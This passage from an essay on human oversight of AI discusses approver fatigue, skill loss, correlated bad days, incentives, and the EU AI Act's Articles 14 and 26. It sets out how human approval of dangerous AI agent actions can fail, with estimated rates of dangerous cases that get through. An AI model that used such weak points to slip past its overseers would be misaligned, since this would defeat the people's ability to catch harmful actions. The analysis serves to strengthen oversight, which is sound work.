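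The article recommends that professionals regularly practise without AI, as pilots practise without the autopilot, and that overseers show they can overrule the system. It supports its claim that overseers lose skill mostly with plausible examples, and it gives no measurements of how quickly this happens. The other two approaches are still weak on this point, because a lawyer can be alert and well rested but out of practice.

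Missing information can matter more than approvers being impaired at the same time. If the documents read by the two approvers who are always impaired on the same days contained no trace of a further 3% of dangerous cases, about 4.9% of dangerous cases would get through. Making the approvers' bad days independent would reduce that to 4.0%, while improving the documents instead would reduce it to 2%.

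There is also a moral objection to focusing on approvers' moods. A company that demands 90-hour weeks and then tests its staff for fatigue may treat a problem it caused as a defect in an employee. No known author makes this exact objection to monitoring the people who approve AI, but Gaube and colleagues make the related point that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. Their framework includes time and resources among the organisational factors that make oversight effective, alongside the overseer's skills and motivation.

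For action approvals, the evidence favours fixing other causes first. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Better information, more practice or a good classifier could have prevented many of those mistakes, but rest could have prevented few, if any. The same conclusion doesn't follow for release decisions, because nobody knows how much of the risk comes from the approvers' condition.

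Incentives can also undermine measures meant to protect against bad days. An executive who badly wants to launch could set lenient criteria in advance or choose an agreeable outside reviewer. But a company can introduce a night's delay before it reforms its incentives, because the delay is a small burden and better incentives would not make up for an executive's lost sleep.

### What Article 14 requires

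European law already requires human oversight of high-risk AI, but it concentrates on skills and authority. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report a talk by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg on the AI Act's oversight rules in *Challenges of Human Oversight*. Under Article 14, oversight must reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights and be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Overseers must be able to intervene, for example by stopping the system or overriding its output. The developer must build suitable oversight measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it. Under Article 26, that organisation must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

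Article 14 belongs to the rules for high-risk systems, which apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as managing workers. It covers the period when a system is in use, so it doesn't govern an executive's decision to release a model. It probably doesn't cover most approvals of a coding agent's actions either, unless the agent is part of a high-risk system.

The article requires overseers to be alert to automation bias, but it has no rule about sleep, fatigue or mood. A lawyer could argue that the "support" in Article 26 includes a reasonable workload and enough rest. Participants in the seminar where Lauber-Rönsberg spoke went further than the law by including self-control in the conditions for effective oversight, and an exhausted overseer may lack it. An organisation could therefore follow the wording of the Act while using overseers these researchers would consider unfit.

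Article 14 normally requires at least two people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority, but the rule would allow both to be at the end of the same night shift.
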